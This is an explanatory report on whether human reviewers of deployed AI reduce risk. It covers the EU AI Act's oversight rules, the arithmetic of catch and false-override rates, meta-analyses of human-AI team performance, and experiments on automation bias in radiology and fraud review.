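# Does Human-in-the-Loop Oversight Reduce the Risks of Deployed AI?

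## What does keeping a human in the loop mean?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, change or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks and welfare offices use this arrangement, and lawmakers often require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites the researcher Ben Green's collection of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of the algorithms governments use. The reasoning behind such rules is that software makes mistakes, so somebody should check its output.

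Suppose a fraud-detection system at a benefits agency gives a claim a high score, and a caseworker opens the file to decide whether to accuse the claimant. The caseworker is the reviewer, the term for anyone who checks an AI output. Dropping the case despite the high score would be an override. The company that built the system is its provider, and the agency that uses it is its deployer.

Michigan ran a similar system without the caseworker. Its unemployment insurance agency used software called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, charged those who did not reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found an error rate of 93%. Even when a person had reviewed the case, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. This comparison does not come from an experiment, and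 the cases that reached a person may have been different to begin with. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud finding.

### In the loop, on the loop and above it

If the agency lets the system send out accusations by itself, while a caseworker watches on a screen and can stop any of them, the caseworker is a human on the loop. When a caseworker on the loop is distracted and does nothing, every accusation goes out, whereas with a caseworker in the loop, the accusations wait. MIDAS had its humans off the loop, because nobody was watching at all.

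Crootof and colleagues treat a person on the loop as a kind of human in the loop. They also count a person who merely rubber-stamps the system's output, because laws so often put people in that position. Other writers reserve the term for people with real influence over the result.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator. Humans left the loop for moving the car up and down when elevator operators were replaced, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing a floor. Similarly, a caseworker who rules on files flagged by the fraud score is in the loop for accusations, but not for the earlier step that determined whose files to flag.

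Oversight by an institution is a different activity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits oversight into layers, with examples from medicine. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient provides real-time oversight. A system designer who monitors the model's performance over many patients, and retrains it when results get worse, provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to order that retraining provides compliance oversight. The designer and the compliance officer can see patterns that are not visible in a single case. Likewise, somebody with a year of records can tell that a system flags one neighbourhood twice as often as the next, which a caseworker cannot tell from one file.

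### The reviewer's task, step by step

A reviewer can stop a wrong output only if they notice a possible problem, judge that the output is wrong, have the power to change it, and do so in time.

Whether a person notices an error depends on what the system shows them. Crootof and colleagues recount how staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took actions in 1979 that uncovered the reactor core. The instruments had shown an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. A caseworker who sees a high score but not the records behind it is in a similar position.

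Judging a system's output often takes information that the system lacks. A program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse a transfusion can see that the estimate does not apply.

It is easy to set up human oversight without giving the overseers the power to change the outcome. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, includes a British example. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS also notes that people with formal power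 to override a system can hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right.

The person in the loop may also have little time. When software flags a social media post as harmful, a moderator may have only seconds to review it and decide.

A reviewer must complete all of these steps to override a wrong output, so their success rates multiply. For example, a caseworker who notices 7 in 10 wrong scores, correctly judges 8 in 10 of those, and has the authority and time to act on 9 in 10 of the scores judged correctly would override about half of the wrong scores (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), even though each step usually succeeds. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides.

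Effective oversight also depends on the overseer's motives. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions". A caseworker whose bonus depends on the number of debts raised may meet the other three conditions and still approve the scores without scrutiny.

### Five problems that people hand to the reviewer

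Companies and lawmakers look to the reviewer for help with at least five problems.

- When nobody can explain an output, the reviewer should check it against the evidence and give the affected person reasons that the system cannot.
- When liability is unclear, the reviewer supplies a person who can answer for the decision. AI systems have no legal personality, as Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out, so a court cannot hold the software itself liable.
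- Model drift is a decline in a deployed model's performance because the data or the world has changed since training. The reviewer should notice that the outputs are getting worse and raise the alarm.
- On privacy, the reviewer should catch uses of personal data that intrude on the people concerned, and in Europe a person's involvement also affects whether the data-protection rules on solely automated decisions apply.
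- Where a system treats some groups worse than others, the reviewer should recognise the bias and correct for it.

Corrêa and colleagues also hope the human will bring empathy, which is harder to specify in a job description. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns that the student has an undiagnosed condition or looks after siblings at home, and changes the assessment accordingly.

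A reviewer is much more likely to catch an odd output, which can stand out in a single file, than drift or unequal treatment, which usually show up only across many files. The one file a caseworker is reviewing may not contain the evidence needed to detect either. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues assign drift to systemic oversight and treat fairness between groups as something to monitor over days or weeks.

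### What the human is there for

Catching mistakes is only one reason to put a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons and complain that policymakers rarely state which ones they have in mind.

The caseworker with the fraud score might be there to correct the system when it has a fact wrong, misses an unusual circumstance or reproduces a bias. The caseworker might also be there to give reasons, so that a claimant who loses benefits can decide whether to accept or fight the decision. Some people think it violates a person's dignity to let a machine decide their livelihood, however accurate it is, and they see the caseworker's presence as a form of respect in itself. The agency may want somebody to be liable. Or the caseworker may be there to slow the process down, since software can do a great deal of harm very quickly. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could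 slow high-frequency trading in the same way, by requiring a person to approve individual trades.

Their other four roles are taking over when the system breaks down, showing that someone acted on the risk, preserving a job, and mediating between the software and the people who deal with it.

A person can succeed in one role and fail in another because the roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs insight into how the system reached the result, but doesn't need to be able to change it. Someone who is there to absorb the blame only has to be present. A caseworker who understands a score but has no authority to reject it can therefore justify decisions but not correct them. Crootof and colleagues describe a worse position, that of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell people that the computer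 won't allow it. The clerk can't correct errors and can explain very little, but can still absorb the blame.

The roles can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues consider a sentencing algorithm that predicts reoffending better than judges do, though they doubt that one exists. They think there might still be good reason to keep the judge, for the sake of dignity and of giving defendants reasons they can accept. That would mean accepting less accuracy to preserve dignity, which is defensible if whoever decides it admits this tradeoff, but often they don't. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a strong incentive to argue that they catch errors, and this argument distracts from other remedies, such as requiring a better algorithm.

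This affects how to read the evidence on oversight. If an experiment finds that reviewers add nothing to accuracy, they have failed as correctors, but the finding doesn't weaken the dignity argument. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person might therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if that person catches no mistakes.

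### Meaningful and effective oversight

The EDPS distinguishes between meaningful and effective oversight. Oversight is meaningful when a person actively helps improve the system's decisions, rather than performing a formality, and can monitor the system in substance. It is effective when the person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better and more accountable.

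The definitions of meaningful and effective oversight overlap, since both mention better decisions. An inspector can learn a lot about whether oversight is meaningful by visiting the office and asking what the caseworker sees, how long each file gets, and what happens to people who override the score. To judge whether it is effective, the inspector has to find out what happened to the claimants. A caseworker with an hour per file and full authority to override might still accept most of the wrong scores, or reject as many right scores as wrong ones.

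Effectiveness also comes in degrees. Gaube and colleagues describe the least demanding form as handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person must identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding form is synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either would alone.

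Pairing a person with a machine can combine human slowness and prejudice with the inflexibility of software just as easily as it can combine a person's grasp of context with a machine's consistency. Crootof and colleagues call the assumption that the strengths will combine automatically the MABA-MABA trap, after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

### What the EU AI Act requires

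The most prominent legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market count as high-risk.

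Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

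1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output in place of checking;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

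The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. When a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system.

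Of the reviewer's four steps, the two articles cover noticing, judging and power fairly well. Neither mentions the time a reviewer needs for each case, unless "necessary support" includes it, and neither sets a minimum catch rate for reviewers.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They criticise how the Act handles it. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs in the deployer's offices, and its causes include motivation and the organisation of work, which the provider does not control. Awareness is also a modest requirement, since a caseworker can know about automation bias and still give in to it. Enforcement looks hard too, because proving that the bias distorted a decision requires knowing what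 the undistorted decision would have been, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can establish this in many cases.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the high-risk rules were due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August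 2030 even without such a change, according to the transitional rules reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

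## How is oversight measured, and do people with AI beat AI alone?

The AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no threshold for effectiveness. To set one, someone has to choose what to compare the reviewed decisions with. An agency can compare them with the decisions of the AI alone to learn whether human review reduces mistakes. It can also compare them with the unaided baseline, which is how well the same people decide without the AI, to learn whether its decisions are at least as good as they were before it bought the software.

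These standards can lead to opposite conclusions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. A travel website that relied on human moderators would therefore gain 14 percentage points in accuracy by giving them the AI, while one that let the AI decide would lose 4 points by adding moderators, and would also have to pay them.

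Vaccaro and colleagues call it augmentation when people with AI do better than people alone. The hotel experiment produced augmentation without synergy, because people with the AI still did worse than the AI alone. The same experimenters also had people classify photos of birds, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. This experiment produced synergy, because people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

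Professionals working with AI can also do worse than AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among those who could consult a language model and 74% among those who used only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it. Access to the model therefore didn't lower physicians' scores, but they missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

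People working with AI can also beat the AI alone but do worse than people did without it. Suppose caseworkers used to judge 85% of claims correctly, and their agency buys a fraud score that is right 60% of the time. If the caseworkers override enough wrong scores to make 75% of final decisions correct, their oversight adds 15 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, but claimants are still worse off than before the agency bought the score.

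Which standard to use depends on what would happen otherwise. Vaccaro and colleagues think augmentation, meaning that people with AI outperform people alone, is a sensible measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. But to judge whether a reviewer makes a deployed system safer, the natural comparison is the same system without the reviewer. A comparison with people working without AI addresses the broader question of whether the agency should have brought in the system at all.

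### The arithmetic of an override

Take a yes/no decision, such as whether a claim is fraudulent. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate (the share of correct outputs the reviewer overrides).

The final decision is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a(1 − f) of cases. It is also right if the AI was wrong and the reviewer overrode it, which happens in (1 − a)h of cases. So:

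final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Without a reviewer, accuracy is simply *a*. The reviewer therefore changes it by (1 − a)h − af, which is the errors repaired minus the errors created. Rearranging, review improves accuracy only if:

h / f > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1, so a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

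Over 10,000 cases, this AI gets 9,500 right and 500 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong outputs fixes 250 errors. If the reviewer also overrides 5% of the correct outputs, they create 475 new errors, and accuracy falls from 95% to 92.75%. A reviewer who catches just as many errors but overrides only 1% of the correct outputs creates 95 new ones, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96.55%.

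The effect of a 5% false override rate is easy to underestimate because the rate applies to the cases the AI got right, which outnumber its errors 19 to 1.

An equivalent rule for yes/no decisions, which an agency can check with an audit, is that review raises accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right. The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another does not improve accuracy.

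The override rate alone is a poor measure of how well a reviewer performs. The reviewer who catches 50% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs overrides 345 of the 10,000 cases, or 3.45%. A reviewer who overrode 345 cases at random would have the same rate, but would correct about 17 errors and create about 328. A rate of zero is more informative, because a reviewer who never overrides anything cannot have caught an error.

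### Better AI raises the bar

As the AI improves, correct outputs increasingly outnumber wrong ones, and the reviewer has to be more selective to do any good.

| AI accuracy | h/f must exceed | Highest tolerable false override rate if the reviewer catches half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The possible gain from human review also shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate. A perfect reviewer could add 20 percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time, but only one point if the AI is right 99% of the time.

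In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an imaginary system, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors diagnose 80% correctly. If a doctor goes with their own opinion whenever it differs from DocBot's, accuracy drops to 80%, because every final decision is the doctor's. The doctor can still be useful, but only by recognizing which disagreements they are right about. This is a different skill from diagnosis, and a doctor could be decent at one and poor at the other.

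In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists experiments in radiology, baggage screening and face matching in which real people with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone. Much of the older research was about people trusting a faulty machine, but when the machine is very accurate, a large share of the damage can come from people not trusting it when they should.

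### When one error is worse than the other

So far every error has counted the same, which is rarely how anyone sees it. Accusing an innocent claimant of fraud is usually worse than missing a fraudulent claim. To allow for this, multiply the bar by the cost of an error the reviewer creates, divided by the cost of an error the reviewer repairs:

h / f > [a / (1 − a)] × (cost of a created error / cost of a repaired error)

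Suppose the AI makes 10,000 accusations, 95% of them correct, and a caseworker overturns 50% of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and 5% of the correct ones (the false override rate). The caseworker clears 250 innocent people but also lets off 475 guilty ones, so the review lowers accuracy. To raise accuracy, the catch rate would have to be more than 19 times the false override rate, and here it is only 10 times. But if a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the catch rate only has to be more than 1.9 times the false override rate for the review to do more good than harm, so the review is well worth having.

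Suppose the same caseworker reviews 10,000 claims that the AI has cleared, and the AI is again right about 95% of them. Each override is now an accusation. The caseworker finds 250 frauds but also accuses 475 innocent people, which is above the limit of 190. So it can make sense to let caseworkers drop accusations freely but make it hard for them to add new ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that in radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful, it may be worth keeping people in the process even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that people reduce the number of those rare errors. They suggest scoring such systems by the expected harm from their errors. To do this, someone has to decide how many missed frauds are as bad as one false accusation, and agencies may be reluctant to put that number in writing. Without it, two people can look at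 the same record of overrides and disagree about whether the oversight works.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can raise their catch rate by becoming more suspicious, but this usually raises their false override rate too. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to measure a reviewer's ability to recognise errors separately from their tendency to suspect them. The theory covers judgments from noisy evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. In oversight, the reviewer judges whether the AI has made an error.

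In a simple model of oversight, the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each AI output and overrides the output when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error given the same evidence, which depends on where the threshold sits. Raw accuracy mixes the two, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains.

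Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas. Applied to overrides, they are:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

response bias: c = −½ [Z(h) + Z(f)]

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, giving 0 for 50%, −1.64 for 5% and −2.33 for 1%. The reviewer with a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 5% therefore has a sensitivity of 1.64 and a bias of 0.82. A higher bias means more reluctance to override.

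Suppose this reviewer gets no better at spotting errors but becomes more reluctant to override the AI, so the false override rate falls to 1% and the catch rate falls to about 25%. Over 10,000 cases with a 95% accurate AI, the reviewer now corrects about 124 errors and introduces 95, which is a small net benefit where there was previously a net harm.

Choosing a better threshold helps only up to a point. If missed errors and false overrides are equally harmful, the best threshold for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.64 catches only about 17% of wrong outputs and overrides about 0.5% of correct ones, for a net gain of roughly 40 correct decisions in 10,000. This reviewer would override so few outputs that they would look much like a rubber stamp to an inspector. A larger gain requires higher sensitivity, such as the 2.33 of the reviewer who catches half of the errors with a false override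 rate of 1%.

The theory also gives a rule for when a caseworker should override the AI on a single file. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which designs tests of how well people work with AI, puts the best threshold at the odds that the output is right, multiplied by the ratio of error costs. If the AI is 95% accurate and both kinds of error are equally costly, the caseworker should override it only when what they find in the file is at least 19 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right.

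More time per file, or access to the records behind a score, could raise caseworkers' sensitivity. A memo telling them to be more critical may only shift their threshold, so that they override more correct and incorrect recommendations alike. The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for could easily have the same effect.

Langer and colleagues extend the account to unfair outputs. Whether a claimant committed fraud is a question of fact, at least in principle, but whether an output is unfair depends on which standard of fairness applies. Nobody can calculate a reviewer's catch rate for unfairness until someone chooses that standard.

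Measuring only accuracy can miss changes in how much evidence people need to reach a conclusion. Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while those who only had the exploration tools kept about the same threshold as those without AI. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but didn't prevent the shift. In a fraud office, a shift like this could mean more false accusations and fewer missed frauds, with no change in the agency's reported accuracy.

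### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, which is close to what regulators mean by a human in the loop.

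The experiments measured many different things, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction because small samples exaggerate the raw figure. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy. If accuracy had been the only concern, it would have been better on average to use the stronger of the two alone.

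The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own opinion. The hotel review and bird examples fit this explanation. The pattern is a problem for oversight, since agencies often buy a system because they expect it to outperform their staff.

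The type of task mattered too. Decisions between fixed options, which include approving or rejecting an output, showed a loss (−0.27). Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (0.19), but it was not distinguishable from zero.

Nearly all of these systems predate the spread of generative AI, so the finding may be out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this with an almost entirely new set of studies. They built a pipeline of AI agents that finds papers, screens them, extracts the numbers and updates the averages as new work appears. By October 2026 it had gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

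The negative figure rests on much less evidence than the positive one. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come from studies that also measured the AI alone. The rest compare people using AI with people alone, so they can't show whether people improve on the AI. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. The gain over people alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains in both collections, which can happen when journals prefer positive results.

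In the newer collection, studies in which people and AI handled different parts of a task also had better results on both standards. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, which was not the case in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in new experiments, because studies that divide the labour may differ from the others in many ways.

Results also vary widely around these averages. I², the share of variation between results that is not due to sampling error, was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026 for the comparison with the better of people alone or AI alone. Almost all of the variation therefore comes from real differences between experiments, including their tasks, participants, systems and measures. Because of these differences, the average g of −0.35 is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular office.

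In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined how much combining human and AI answers could improve accuracy. They gave the same questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception to more than 420 people recruited online and to the language model GPT-5-mini. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote 49.9%. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy.

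The rules that Xu and colleagues tested were based on how confident the model and the people were. The best rule added 0.4 points, too small a gain to distinguish from chance in a study of that size. They also showed people the model's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant. The participants were not experts, and specialists might well have correctly answered more of the questions the model got wrong.

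### Why the office may differ from the laboratory

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose to study may not resemble the way organisations use AI. Some differences make oversight look worse in the laboratory than it would be at work. A participant judging a hotel review sees the same text as the AI, but a caseworker can phone the claimant, and a physician may know that the patient refuses blood transfusions. Information that the AI lacks is probably a reviewer's best source of sensitivity, and an experiment with a fixed set of images or texts removes it by design. Many participants are also crowdworkers, who benefited less from AI than other participants in the 2026 collection.

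Other differences point the opposite way. The AI in these experiments is often wrong about a quarter of the time, so participants see errors often enough to stay alert and only have to clear a bar of about 3. When a system is right 99% of the time, the bar is 99, and its reviewer may go all morning without seeing a mistake. Experiments are also too short to show what happens to someone's skills after a year of approving outputs, and a single accuracy score doesn't reflect how serious the remaining errors are.

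The variation between studies, as measured by I², and the differences between laboratory and workplace conditions are good reasons to distrust a blanket claim that oversight fails, but they are not evidence that it works. A deployer would have to show that with its own catch rate and false override rate.

### When people and AI make different mistakes

The strongest result in favour of combining people and AI comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors, along with 40,762 diagnoses by physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They simulated groups of doctors, groups of models and groups of both, and found that the mixed groups were the most accurate.

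Zöller and colleagues combined the answers with a weighted vote. Each doctor or model supplies a ranked list of diagnoses. The top diagnosis scores 1, the next ½, the next ⅓ and so on. Each score is then multiplied by a weight based on how accurate that doctor or model has been on other cases. Suppose a model lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a doctor lists only the blood clot. With equal weights, the clot wins by 1.5 to 1, although the model ranked pneumonia first.

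Adding a single physician improved the results of every model, even though most models were better than the average physician, because physicians and models made different errors. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and groups of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. The models tended to agree with one another more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model was less useful than a physician for catching these errors.

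The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes these errors as cancelling each other out. This works particularly well for open-ended questions. The study's medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so a doctor and a model that are both wrong will seldom give the same wrong diagnosis. The correct diagnosis therefore tends to get more votes than any single wrong one. A yes/no decision has only one wrong answer, so everyone who is mistaken votes for it.

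The cases were text only, without real patients, and the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound on what clinics could expect. The models are also old, and doctors might add less to a newer one. The gain from adding people was already smallest for the best model in the study.

### Pooling answers is not the same as reviewing them

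The doctors in that study diagnosed the cases without seeing the models' answers, and a formula then combined the diagnoses in a vote. A reviewer in a hospital sees the AI's diagnosis, forms an opinion under its influence and then makes the final decision. That requires doctors who can tell when the AI is wrong, whereas the vote only requires doctors who are good at diagnosis.

A reviewer can also mistake the AI's agreement for independent evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models what happens when the person and the AI rely partly on the same information and the person neglects the overlap. If a caseworker worries about a missed appointment and the fraud score is high because of that same appointment, their agreement rests on only one piece of evidence. Whether the AI then improves or worsens the person's decision depends on how much information they share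 and how badly the person misjudges the overlap.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared pooling with review, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. In pooling, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Pooling was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

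The reason is that people usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed with them. They switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, and it contradicted people with correct advice more often (21% of all cases) than with wrong advice (13%). On these averages, reviewers overrode about 14 correct outputs and repaired about 10 wrong ones per 100 cases, so by the rule for overrides they made the AI's results slightly worse.

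The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, twice as often as people who had received its advice. They were much worse at stopping its errors, rejecting its wrong answers only 47% of the time. The method is more accurate because it loses fewer of the AI's correct answers, even though it lets more of the AI's mistakes through.

Pooling also takes more staff, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. Its advantage depends on counting all errors equally. Per 100 cases, pooling gained about 8 correct decisions where the AI was right and lost about 3 where the AI was wrong. If letting an AI error through is more than about three times as bad as overturning a correct output, ordinary review is better.

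## Why do reviewers miss AI errors?

When a reviewer misses an AI error, the override log records only that they approved the output. The reviewer may have trusted the AI too much, stopped paying attention, lost the skill needed to see the problem, or never had time to open the file. An agency that wants reviewers to catch more errors needs to know which of these happened, because a course on automation bias, for example, won't help a caseworker who has only forty seconds per claim.

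### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

A caseworker who accuses an innocent claimant because the fraud score was high has followed a wrong alert, which is called an error of commission. Failing to act because the system raised no alert is an error of omission, as when a caseworker approves a fraudulent claim because its score was low.

An experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), measured errors of commission. Nine readers checked 20 cases, with and without AI, for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. In some cases the AI had marked harmless anatomy. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they saw the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group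 made only 30 such readings with the AI and 30 without, so the moderately experienced group's drop was four readings.

Errors of omission, in which reviewers miss what the AI failed to flag, can be just as large. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its 60 examinations contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, but the readers' results without the AI show that they were capable of finding many of the cancers they missed with it.

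A false mark is easier to catch than a missing one because it shows the reader where to look. To find what the AI missed, the reader has to search the whole image as if there were no AI, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Many offices also give their reviewers no chance to catch omissions. If caseworkers see only the cases with high scores, they can't catch any fraud that the AI scored low.

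### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It can produce automation bias even in reviewers who look at the evidence, because they already have the AI's answer in mind.

The best-known demonstration is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez discusses. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

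| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but still misread most of the mammograms.

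The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using an actual AI, which let them decide when the advice would be wrong. A real system may fail mainly on difficult images that radiologists would misread anyway, which would make it hard to tell whether the advice or the image caused the mistake.

The drop from about 80% to 20% compares right advice with wrong advice, and right advice probably helped, so the harm relative to having no advice could be smaller. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez notes is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment shows that experienced professionals can follow bad advice on a task they know well, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how often they do so in a screening clinic.

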